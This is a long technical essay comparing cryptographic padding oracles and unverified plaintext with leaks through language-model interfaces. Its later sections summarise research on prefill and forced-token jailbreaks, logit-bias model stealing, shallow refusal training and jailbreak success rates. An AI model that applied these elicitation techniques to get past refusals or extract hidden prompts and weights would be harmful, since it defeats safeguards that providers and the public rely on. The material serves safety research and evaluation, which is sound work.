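In 2013, Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues explained the contradiction in *On Symmetric Encryption with Distinguishable Decryption Failures*. The game returns the same symbol, ⊥, for every invalid ciphertext, but real TLS servers failed in two ways that an attacker could tell apart. The proofs were correct, but they didn't include the second kind of failure as an output. HCBC's proof had left out the same information. Paterson had co-written a 2011 proof for TLS that assumed an attacker couldn't tell why decryption failed. Two years later, Lucky Thirteen showed that real implementations didn't meet this assumption.

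Boldyreva and colleagues changed the definition so that decryption can return any of several errors, ⊥₁, ⊥₂, … ⊥ₙ. Errors that arrive at different times can count as different errors. Under this definition, a well-known theorem no longer holds. According to the theorem, a scheme withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks if it hides messages from an attacker who sees only encryptions, and if nobody without the key can produce a new valid ciphertext. The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker can't forge a valid ciphertext, every attempt gets the answer ⊥, which carries no information because anyone could give it without the key. With several errors, someone without the key wouldn't know which one to return, so the error may give the attacker information.

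Boldyreva and colleagues also proved that padding a message, encrypting it and then computing a MAC over the ciphertext is secure under the new definition, for any padding rule and any set of errors from the encryption step. The encryption must hide messages from an attacker who sees only encryptions, and the MAC must be strongly unforgeable. They acknowledged that theorists could keep assuming identical errors and treat the rest as a programming matter, but they considered this dangerous because past attacks show how hard it is to make errors identical in practice.

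### Releasing text before the check has finished

Even when it allows for several errors, the definition assumes that the receiver holds the text back until the check succeeds. Some devices have too little memory to do this. TLS 1.2 lets a sender put up to 16,384 bytes into one protected record, and large records are difficult for devices with little memory, according to a 2018 standard published by the RFC Editor. Other systems, such as real-time streaming and some optical networks, can't wait for the check and pass on decrypted data immediately to reduce delay.

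When a receiver outputs decrypted text before verifying it, cryptographers call this the release of unverified plaintext. Andreeva, Bogdanov and colleagues first studied it formally in 2014, in *How to Securely Release Unverified Plaintext in Authenticated Encryption*. They treated a padding oracle as a partial view of unverified plaintext, since the attacker learns one property of the text without seeing the text itself. To study the full view, they split the receiver's work into a decryption step that always outputs text and a verification step that only accepts or rejects, and let the attacker use both.

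Cryptographers identified a property, called plaintext awareness, that makes decrypted text harmless to reveal. An encryption scheme has this property if a program without the key, called an extractor, can imitate the decryption step so well that an attacker can't tell the difference. The real decryptions then give the attacker nothing they couldn't have produced alone.

Counter mode turns a block cipher into a stream cipher by generating random-looking bits from the key and a starting value, then XORing them with the text. It fails this test if the attacker can choose the starting value, even if no two encryptions can use the same one. The attacker picks a starting value, has an arbitrary ciphertext C decrypted with it, gets back M and computes M ⊕ C, which gives the bits for that starting value. The attacker can now predict how any text of that length will look when encrypted with the same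 value. An extractor without the key would have had to invent M, and the next real encryption with that value would reveal this. If the system picks the starting values at random, the attacker can't run this check, and counter mode passes.

AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption that AlFardan and Paterson had recommended as a remedy for Lucky Thirteen, depends for its security on the receiver withholding the decrypted text until it passes the authentication check. If the receiver releases the text earlier, GCM gives no more protection than counter mode, and Andreeva and colleagues found that it isn't plaintext aware.

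Plaintext awareness also has a stricter version. In the weaker version, the extractor has access to the messages the attacker has had encrypted, so the test only measures what the attacker learns beyond them. The weaker version therefore doesn't protect an intercepted message. With counter mode, an attacker could flip one bit of the encrypted message, have it decrypted and read everything else. The stricter version covers this case by withholding the earlier encryptions from the extractor. Andreeva and colleagues classified about a dozen schemes and found only one that met the stricter version, a design that scrambles the whole message as a single unit. They still advised keeping unverified text hidden from attackers wherever possible.

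Unverified text can also help an attacker forge messages. Andreeva and colleagues treated forgery as a separate property, so a designer had to prove ordinary security, plaintext awareness and resistance to forgery one by one. Chang, Datta and colleagues (2019) write in *Release of Unverified Plaintext* that many designers skipped plaintext awareness because it requires constructing an extractor. Their model, for schemes that don't depend on unrepeated starting values, combines the three properties into one test. The attacker faces either the real encryption, decryption and verification, or a random function, an extractor and a verifier that always rejects. They proved that a scheme passes this test exactly when it has all three properties.

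Chang and colleagues also found a simple forgery against SUNDAE, a scheme for small devices that five entries in a US standards competition used. SUNDAE's designers had warned against releasing unverified text, so the attack didn't contradict their claims. One of the repairs just sets a single bit to 1 after computing the tag.

### Probabilities as unverified plaintext

None of this work concerns language models, but it describes a filtered model better than the padding oracle does. In the example of the codename "Heron", the model computes the output distribution, which corresponds to decryption, and a decoding filter then restricts which tokens can appear, which corresponds to verification. If the service returns the model's own probabilities, as vLLM does by default when a caller asks for them, it reveals the result of the first step regardless of the result of the second.

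A leak like a padding error would reveal only that the filter had stepped in, and the caller would have to work out the name from many such replies. Here a single reply can contain the name itself. Plaintext awareness also suggests a test for whether a list of probabilities is harmless. The list passes if a program that had never seen the system prompt could produce one that the caller couldn't tell from the real one. The list for "Heron" fails because such a program would have no way to determine which name to put at the top.

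The comparison is weaker in other respects. A ciphertext and a key determine one plaintext before any query, and decryption returns it exactly. A codename in a system prompt also exists beforehand, but the model's probabilities are only evidence of it, because the model might give a high probability to a name it has made up. A memorised passage exists beforehand too, in the training data, but each distribution covers only one of its tokens, so a single distribution can't reveal the whole passage.

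Advice that the model would have to compose doesn't exist before the query. The first distribution covers only possible opening words. Showing it releases a little unverified text, but the caller can't recover a finished answer from it because the model hasn't computed one.

The two checks also serve different purposes. A cipher's check rejects forgeries, which often decrypt to gibberish, and an attacker can use the gibberish only because it has a known relation to a real message. A refusal filter blocks text that contains, or seems to contain, something protected. The blocked text may be exactly what the caller wanted, so releasing it could do more damage than releasing a cipher's rejected text.

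Trained refusal doesn't fit the padding-oracle comparison because it shapes the token probabilities themselves. The visible probabilities therefore don't show what the output was before a check.

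## What model interfaces show and what they let the caller choose

An attacker with a padding oracle sends altered ciphertexts and watches how the server reacts. Developers usually reach a language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Some APIs give developers comparable abilities by letting them choose some of the tokens, read the token probabilities, or both. So whether a codename like "Heron" can leak depends on the interface as well as the model.

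### Reading probabilities

Services that offer logprobs return them alongside the text. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the interface the company recommends for its newest models, describes a typical format. A developer can request the logprob of each token in the answer, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives and their logprobs. Refusals are a separate type of content, which contains the model's explanation and has no field for logprobs.

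Without logprobs, a caller can still estimate a token's probability by asking the same question many times, though a logprob would give it in one request. If there is no filter and the system samples at random, a token with a probability of 0.70 will turn up about 70 times in 100. The estimate is rough, since 100 tries leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may not turn up for thousands of tries.

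Repeating the query also fails once a decoding filter bans the token. "Heron" then never appears in the text, so a caller who counts answers learns nothing about the 0.70 probability that the model computed for it.

Developers have ordinary uses for these numbers. Dong suggests sending a classification to a human reviewer when the top two labels are close, or accepting it automatically only when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%. Another suggestion is an autocomplete feature that offers the most likely next words.

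### Choosing tokens

Logit bias lets the caller adjust the scores. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, documents the feature for two of its interfaces. The caller names a token and a number between −100 and 100, and the service adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. Since softmax takes the exponential of each logit, adding a bias b multiplies the token's share by exp(b). A token with probability p then has the probability

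p′ = p × exp(b) / [1 − p + p × exp(b)]

In the Heron example, the model gives "confidential" a probability of 0.20 before any filter acts. A bias of 1 raises this to 0.40 and a bias of 2 to 0.65. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which makes almost any token practically certain. A bias of −100 practically rules it out.

If a decoding filter bans a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, a caller can't use logit bias to undo the ban, because adding a bias of 100 to minus infinity still gives minus infinity.

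Prefill works on the text instead of the scores. The caller writes the beginning of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. In a harmless example from Google, a developer asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello world" and starts the answer with "Translation:". Developers used prefill to skip introductory remarks or make the model answer in JSON, a common data format.

According to OpenAI's reference page, a developer can include messages in the model's role, which OpenAI presumes the model wrote in previous exchanges. Unlike prefill, these messages add to the context without starting the next answer.

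Some features give the caller a weaker form of control. Forced tool use makes the model call a program, such as a calendar search, instead of replying in text. Structured outputs restrict the answer to a format the caller defines. Dong's restaurant example used a structured output to limit the answer to three labels, but the model still chose among them.

Someone who runs the weights on their own computer needs none of these features, because they can read every logit and put any token at any position. The table shows the four combinations of reading and choosing, with the Heron filter still on.

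| Can the caller read probabilities? | Can the caller choose tokens? | What the caller gets | What this means for "Heron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Finished text, as in an ordinary chatbot | The caller sees "confidential", however often they ask |
| Yes | No | Text, plus the likeliest tokens at each step | "Heron" tops the list if the service computes the list before filtering |
| No | Yes | Text that follows the caller's own opening or adjusted scores | The answer may change, but the filter still keeps the model from emitting "Heron" |
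| Yes | Yes | Probabilities after any text the caller supplies | The caller can check how likely "Heron" is at any point in any sentence |

To measure models' memorisation of books, Cooper and colleagues needed both to force tokens and to read their probabilities. Without forcing tokens, they would have seen probabilities only along the text the model generated. If they could force tokens but not read probabilities, they would have had to sample many continuations and count the exact copies.

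### What each filter still sees

When refusal is trained into a model, no separate program could inspect a forced token. Training still affects what the model writes after that token, but much of a refusal depends on how the answer begins. A model that would have opened with "I can't" instead continues an answer that begins differently.

Suppose training has made the assistant so reluctant that it starts a sentence naming the project in only 1 of 1,000 answers, but that once it has started such a sentence, it completes it with the right name 80% of the time. By the chain rule for probabilities, an assistant that writes the whole sentence itself reveals the name this way with a probability of 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. If the caller writes the start of the sentence, the probability rises to 0.8.

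These figures are invented, and training could lower the second as well as the first. A model can also refuse halfway through a sentence. But a developer who tests a model only on answers it starts itself will measure the product of the two figures and learn little about the second.

An output check can evaluate only the text the service passes to it. If it receives the whole answer, it can evaluate the forced opening and the model's continuation together and block them as usual. If it receives only the newly generated part, it may miss the meaning of a continuation that looks harmless without its opening. Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers++ to avoid this kind of failure.

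The forced text is not itself a leak, because the caller wrote it and already knows it. What matters is what the model adds.

Leaks through visible probabilities are harder for an output check to catch. The emitted word, "confidential", passes the check, and the check doesn't cover the probability list, which contains "Heron", unless the service submits that list too.

A decoding filter checks every token the model proposes, whatever the caller wrote before it. But some filters also need the earlier text. If the caller wrote the first part of a memorised passage, the filter by Ippolito and colleagues can recognise the passage only if it checks the caller's words together with the model's.

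### What short lists gave away in 2024

Providers had long assumed that a short list of probabilities was safe to show. In March 2024, two papers found that such lists revealed facts about the model itself. Both papers used a property of the last step before softmax. The model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, which is a few thousand entries long. It then multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

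u = W × h

The logits all come from the few thousand numbers in h, so they can't vary in 100,000 independent ways even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

For example, suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, h is a single number, and W is (2, 1, −1). When h is 2, the logits are (4, 2, −2), and when h is 0.5, they are (1, 0.5, −0.5). Every possible set of logits lies on one line in three-dimensional space. An outsider who saw enough of them would notice the line and conclude that h has only one entry. The direction of the line would also reveal W, up to its scale.

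Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta applied this idea to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated that its h had about 4,096 entries, a figure OpenAI hadn't published, and that the queries needed to find this out cost less than $1,000. They also argued that this kind of leak can be useful to the public, because the set of logits a model can produce works as a signature that customers could use to detect when a provider has changed the model without telling them.

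In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the table W itself from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Their copy matched the real table except for a change of coordinates. They estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000.

Neither group needed the full list of logits. OpenAI's interface showed only the top few tokens, but it also let callers set a logit bias, and callers could combine the two features to recover scores for tokens outside the top few. Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers could refuse any request that used both. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make the attack harder.

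The attacks recovered a model's dimensions and part of its weights, so they don't show that a refused answer or a hidden prompt leaks in the same way. But they do show that a caller who can influence the scores isn't limited to the few entries in a list. Carlini and colleagues could even recover the differences between logits without seeing any probabilities, by applying biases and observing which token the model returned. Chen and Gong (October 2026) reported in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that logit bias alone can disclose a model's original scores, not just the differences between them.

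### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

By late 2026, the largest providers had withdrawn many of these features from their newest models. These models now commonly write out their reasoning before they answer, and the caller doesn't see most of it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove all logprob options from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, which the guide ranks highest for intelligence, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so neither returns logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so developers can get either reasoning or probabilities from them, but not both in the same answer.

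The same rule covers temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. OpenAI gives no reason for the rule. The guide doesn't mention logit bias, which OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 rejected.

Logprobs from a reasoning model would also be harder to interpret. If the hidden reasoning has already reached an answer, the answer's first token may have a probability close to 1, even if the outcome was uncertain when the reasoning began.

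The restriction goes back to OpenAI's first reasoning model, according to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The developer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how confident the model was in its answers, and had to give this up when switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

For several later models, the rule was unclear even to developers who tested it. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the logprob of the sampled token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other two failed with a general server error when a user asked for more than one. Someone later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. One user objected that OpenAI should either support the option or tell users in the error message that it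 is prohibited. These tests were informal, and the failures may have come from a fault in the service rather than a policy.

### Google's rules in late 2026

Google promoted logprobs and then withdrew them within about a year. Dong's post introduced them in July 2025 on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example model. Callers could get up to 20 alternatives per token.

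The preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also returned logprobs for a while. A developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now failed with an error that the model didn't support the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", with no reason given. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but the error message is consistent with this one.

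Google's newer programming interface, the Interactions API, has no logprob settings. When LossFunctionary pointed this out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was again that the omission was intentional, and that Google had "streamlined" the interface.

Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs when J_Kvt tested it, but in September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models in its Gemini API to customers who had actively used them before (Google, 2026). Google said it did this to keep enough capacity, and did not mention logprobs.

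The documentation is clearer about prefill. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July 2026, a request that ends with text in the model's role returns an error. Google's guide says this applies to "all future Gemini model releases", which would include the Gemini 4 models released in October and November. Developers who used prefill to control the format should use a system instruction or structured outputs instead.

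According to the same guide, the service now ignores temperature and two related settings, and future generations will reject them. *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model's page on Google Cloud, adds that the model rejects custom frequency and presence penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

The forum reply about logprobs covers only the 3.X models, so it leaves open whether Gemini 4 returns them. Gemini 4 follows the trend towards compulsory reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon offer four levels of thinking, from low to extra high, and return an error if a developer asks for "minimal".

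### Anthropic's rules in late 2026

Anthropic has mostly changed what the caller can choose. Prefill was once a standard feature of the Claude models, but it now returns an error on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Model Migration Guide* recommends structured outputs as the replacement in most cases. The change surprised some users. In June 2026, a customer posted an error log under the title *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, which included the message "This model does not support assistant message prefill".

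Anthropic's smallest models followed later, with Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can break on the new model because prefill and the sampling settings can each return an error.

Anthropic next removed forced tool use. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model returns an error if a developer requires it to call a tool, whether a specific one or any available one. The same applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Developers can still offer tools and let the model decide whether to use them, or forbid tools entirely. Anthropic advises developers who want the model to use a tool to explain in the prompt when it applies. By contrast, Microsoft's reference for OpenAI's models still documents a setting that forces a tool call.

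Anthropic gives no reason for ending forced tool use, and neither Anthropic nor Google explains the end of prefill. The model can refuse to follow the replacements, such as a system instruction or a sentence in the prompt, but it can't refuse a token that is already part of its answer. Structured outputs are a partial exception because they still enforce a format.

Opus 5.5 also always reasons before it answers, and developers can no longer turn this off. The model returns its reasoning in "thinking blocks", which are empty by default. When the developer's program sends a block back with the next request, the service checks whether anything before the block has changed, including the system prompt and earlier messages. For accounts created since the end of August 2026, a change produces an error by default. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, enforce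 the check for every account.

Like a message authentication code, this check lets the service detect changes to earlier text, but only when a request includes one of these blocks. It does not test whether the text is harmful.

### Models with downloadable weights

None of these rules apply to someone who has downloaded a model's weights. They can compute the full output distribution at every step, for any text, and no provider can switch off that access. If they use vLLM, they can also choose whether it reports the raw or the filtered probabilities.

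Output checks and decoding filters offer no protection in this case either, because they are separate programs that the user can leave out. Of the three kinds of refusal filter, only trained refusal comes with the weights, and further training can change it too.

Cooper and colleagues used this access to score whole books, and Fedzechkina and colleagues needed it to compare the complete set of logits with the top 20. Results from such models show what the probabilities contain, but a customer of GPT-6 Astra couldn't repeat the measurements on that model because its interface returns no probabilities.

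A company that hosts an open-weight model can also hide token probabilities in its interface. But anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and calculate the probabilities.

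## What remains in the probabilities when a model refuses

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its trained refusal, and can see exactly how that training changed the probabilities. Developers of open-weight models often publish both a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat version, which has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. By comparing the two, researchers can measure how much refusal training lowers the probability of an unwanted answer, and how long the effect lasts once an answer has begun.

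### The gap between "Sorry" and "Certainly"

Most refusals begin with one of a few tokens, such as "Sorry", "No" or "cannot", and helpful answers tend to begin with others, such as "Certainly" or "Here's". Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, used this to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing. Their refusal–affirmation logit gap is the difference between two logits at the first step of the answer:

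Δ₀ = ℓ(refusal) − ℓ(affirmation)

Here ℓ(refusal) is the highest logit of any token on a list of refusal openings, and ℓ(affirmation) is the highest on a list of helpful openings. Li and Liu built the lists from the first tokens of replies to harmful and harmless questions. A positive gap means the model favours refusing.

Softmax divides every token's share by the same total, which cancels out when comparing two tokens. At a temperature of 1, the likeliest refusal opening is therefore exp(Δ₀) times as probable as the likeliest helpful one. The version of the paper accepted for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the gap for three small models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench:

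| Model | Median gap, base version | Median gap, chat version | How much likelier the chat version makes the refusal opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | About 4.5 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | About 330,000 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | About 2.7 million times |

The gap was wider in the chat model than in its own base version for 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. These figures can't be used to rank the three families, because the size of the gap depends on how each model divides text into tokens and on which tokens are on the lists.

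When the models always took the most probable token, between 92.1% and 98.8% of their answers began with a token on the refusal list. The first token therefore usually determines whether the model refuses. Most of the exceptions began with a longer preamble, such as "I'm sorry, but".

Li and Liu also altered the requests and found that the more an alteration narrowed the gap, the more often the models complied. They treat this result mainly as a consistency check because their method searched for alterations that narrow the gap, although random alterations showed the same pattern.

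Even a gap of 12.7 leaves the helpful opening with some probability, but ordinary sampling would almost never pick it. Someone who reads the gap learns how strongly the model tends to refuse, but the opening word, "Certainly", contains none of the answer.

Researchers can also compare whole replies instead of first tokens. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a refusal margin for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse:

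m = log P(refusal | request) − log P(helpful answer | request)

This margin covers every token of both replies, not just the opening. But researchers need a correct helpful answer to compute it, just as Cooper and colleagues needed the true passages to measure memorisation of books.

### Refusals that rest on the first few tokens

If refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins, it may leave the rest almost untouched. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable".

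To measure how much these openings alone reduce harmful answers, the researchers tested base models, which had no refusal training. Without a forced opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When their answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", these figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who open a sentence this way don't go on to help. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by training it to produce the right opening and changing little else.

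Qi and colleagues then measured where the training had actually made a difference. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, where p(t) is the chat model's probability for t and q(t) is the base model's. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. The researchers computed D at each position in a set of harmful answers they had prepared. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

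Later work describes the same pattern. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) treats the opening tokens as a learned shortcut that steers the rest of the reply, and *SafeThinker* (2026) expresses the finding as an approximation. After the first few tokens,

P_chat(next token | text so far) ≈ P_base(next token | text so far)

In the invented example, refusal training made the assistant unlikely to begin a forbidden sentence but did not reduce its high probability of completing one correctly. Qi and colleagues found much the same in real chat models. The models almost never gave harmful answers when they wrote the opening themselves. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose with the length of that beginning, to over 50%.

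They blame the way developers train refusal. People who write example replies rarely start to help and then change their minds, so the model sees few examples of a late refusal. In the next stage, developers score the model on its own replies. By then, those replies nearly always open with a refusal, so the model is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Adding examples of late refusals to the training made the models in the study more robust.

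### How likely is a disallowed answer?

Neither the gap nor the divergence gives the chance that a user will receive a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for individual requests as the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled reply to a given request shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that samples one reply per request records only whether the behaviour appeared, not how probable it was. The researchers found that many requests had a small but nonzero probability, including some that the model refused nearly every time.

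Small probabilities matter when a model handles many requests. If n requests have the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

P(at least one harmful reply) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. A developer who tried only 1,000 of these requests would probably see none.

Jones and colleagues used small tests to predict the highest probability in much larger sets of requests. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For most of these tests, they used logprobs to compute the probability of a particular answer chosen in advance. This is fast, but they acknowledge that this probability may not match the chance of getting useful instructions in some other wording.

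In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether, for a given model, request and sampling method, any single disallowed reply has a probability above a certain threshold.

P(r | request) ≥ τ and J(request, r) = 1

J is a judge that returns 1 for a disallowed reply and 0 for any other, and τ is the threshold. This is called the jailbreak oracle problem. The term "oracle" comes from theoretical computer science, where it means an imagined device that answers a given type of question. The jailbreak oracle has little in common with a padding oracle, because the tester has full access to the model's probabilities and isn't trying to extract a secret from a server.

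The threshold has to fall as replies get longer, because the probability of any exact text shrinks with every token. Lin and colleagues set τ = ε × L, where L is the average probability of an ordinary reply of the same length. In their main tests ε was 1/10,000, so a disallowed reply counted if it was at least 1/10,000 as probable as an ordinary one. They liken this to a jailbreak that turns up once in 10,000 replies. But the threshold applies to one exact text, and a model can word a harmful answer in many ways, so the threshold doesn't measure the chance that a user will see any harmful answer.

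A "yes" comes with proof, namely the reply itself. A "no" requires ruling out every possible reply above the threshold. With ten candidates at each step, even a 20-token reply has 10²⁰ versions, so many searches end without a verdict. Lin and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for each of 128 requests:

| Model | Requests for which the search found a disallowed reply |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 95.3% |
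| Gemma 3 4B | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0% |

These are minimum figures because many requests timed out. For Llama 3.1 8B, 69.5% of requests timed out and only about 6% ended in a definite no. For the 70B version, 41.4% timed out and about 45% ended in a definite no, so its lower rate is better supported than the 8B model's.

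The rates also depend on the threshold and the sampling method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 12.5% with ε at 1 and 31.3% with ε at 1 in 100 million. Changing only the sampling method raised it above 90%, because some methods can still select very unlikely tokens and others discard them. A refusal rate measured under one sampling method may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under another.

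### An early test with forced tokens

In *Make Them Spill the Beans!* (December 2023), Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested whether someone who can see a model's token probabilities and choose its tokens can still get an answer the model refuses to give. They forced models to continue from low-ranked tokens on 50 questions that the models were supposed to refuse. Across five open-weight models, they reported success on 92% of the questions at the first attempt and 98% within five attempts.

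The paper compares its 92% success rate with 62% for earlier attacks, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the 62% comes from one earlier attack on a single model, Llama 2 70B. On that model, forcing tokens succeeded on 94% of the questions on the first try. The gap was much smaller when each method was allowed five attempts, with the earlier attack reaching 92% and the new one 100%.

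The number of visible probabilities made a large difference to some models. With only the top five visible, success on Llama 2 70B fell to 4 of 50 questions. It was 38 of 50 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-instruct, which never showed more than five, and 23 of 50 on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from forcing the start of an open-weight model's answer, without using its token probabilities. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models this way and got harmful answers from all of them, often with success rates above 95%, although some newer reasoning models partly resisted.

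In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how often models still refuse once a harmful answer is under way. On AdvBench, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after a short harmful opening, even for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate also fell below 25% when the opening was longer. The team looked for refusal phrases in the text that followed, so these figures show that the models stopped declining but not whether they wrote anything useful.

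Li and Liu's results give some support to restricting what callers can see. Their method for narrowing the gap works best with the scores of every token. With only the top 20 visible, its first choice matched the one based on all the scores for at most 18% of requests. Alterations developed on open models succeeded 5.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 4.0% for a simple baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

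For reasoning models, the gap is as hard to interpret as other logprobs, because the reasoning may determine the refusal before the answer begins.

### A forced answer is generated, not decrypted

Suppose a bank trains its assistant to refuse to plan holidays, and a customer asks it to plan a day out in Helsinki. For the first word of its reply, the assistant might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.97 and "Start" a probability of 0.001. The customer could read the whole list of probabilities for that word without finding any museums, ferries or opening times, because those details would come much later in the reply.

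If the customer can force the answer to begin with "Start", the model computes another distribution, for the next token. A few tokens later the text might read "Start at the", with "harbour", "cathedral" and "market" as the most likely continuations. Two customers who choose differently end up with different plans, and neither plan existed before they chose. By contrast, two attackers who use a padding oracle on the same encrypted block always recover the same text, whatever random bytes they start with, because the sender fixed that text before either attack began.

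The attackers also know when they are right, because valid padding confirms each byte. Nothing confirms the details of the holiday plan in this way. If the assistant writes that a ferry leaves at ten, a high probability for "ten" means that the word fits the text so far, and the customer would still have to look up the timetable.

The same problem affects the success rates in the 2023 study. At least two of its authors read each answer and judged whether it was harmful, relevant, complete and clear. They didn't check whether the answers to the 50 questions were true, and explicitly assumed that the models had true knowledge of the subject. Struppek and colleagues didn't check either, since checking would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect most of the answers to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

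### The knowledge was in the weights

One reply is that a model can't give a correct answer unless it learned the facts somewhere, so a refusal hides knowledge already in the weights. On this view, it matters little whether the caller decrypts a text or has the model write one. Zhang and colleagues took this position in 2023, arguing that a model retains anything harmful it has learned, that this knowledge can be forced out, and that the safest solution may be to remove it.

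Nothing in a model's weights identifies one continuation as the real answer. If the caller supplies an opening and the system always picks the most probable token, the weights determine every word that follows, so the continuation is in a sense as fixed as a plaintext. But they determine a different continuation for every opening, including openings that lead to nonsense.

Whether a model keeps its knowledge behind a refusal is partly a question for experiments, and researchers can test it with questions that are harmless and have known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology, got past the refusals in eight ways and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that is lost:

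tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The tax is the drop in accuracy between the model without the added refusals and the model once researchers had got past them, counting only the questions it then answered. In mathematics, the tax was as high as 92% for some methods and close to zero for others, even when the methods were about equally good at getting an answer. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still give wrong answers. But the methods with almost no tax show that the refusals had left the model's abilities intact.

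Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest level of reasoning. Across the models, accuracy fell less on questions that mainly required recall than on questions that required several steps of reasoning. The loss was 12.0% on the test that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. All the questions were multiple-choice, and choosing a correct answer is easier than writing one. The researchers altered the prompts rather than forcing tokens.

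Struppek and colleagues tried forced openings on harmless mathematics problems. Two versions of Qwen3-Next lost little or no accuracy with most of the openings. The larger gpt-oss model, which had to answer without its usual reasoning, lost 10 to 54 percentage points with almost all of them.

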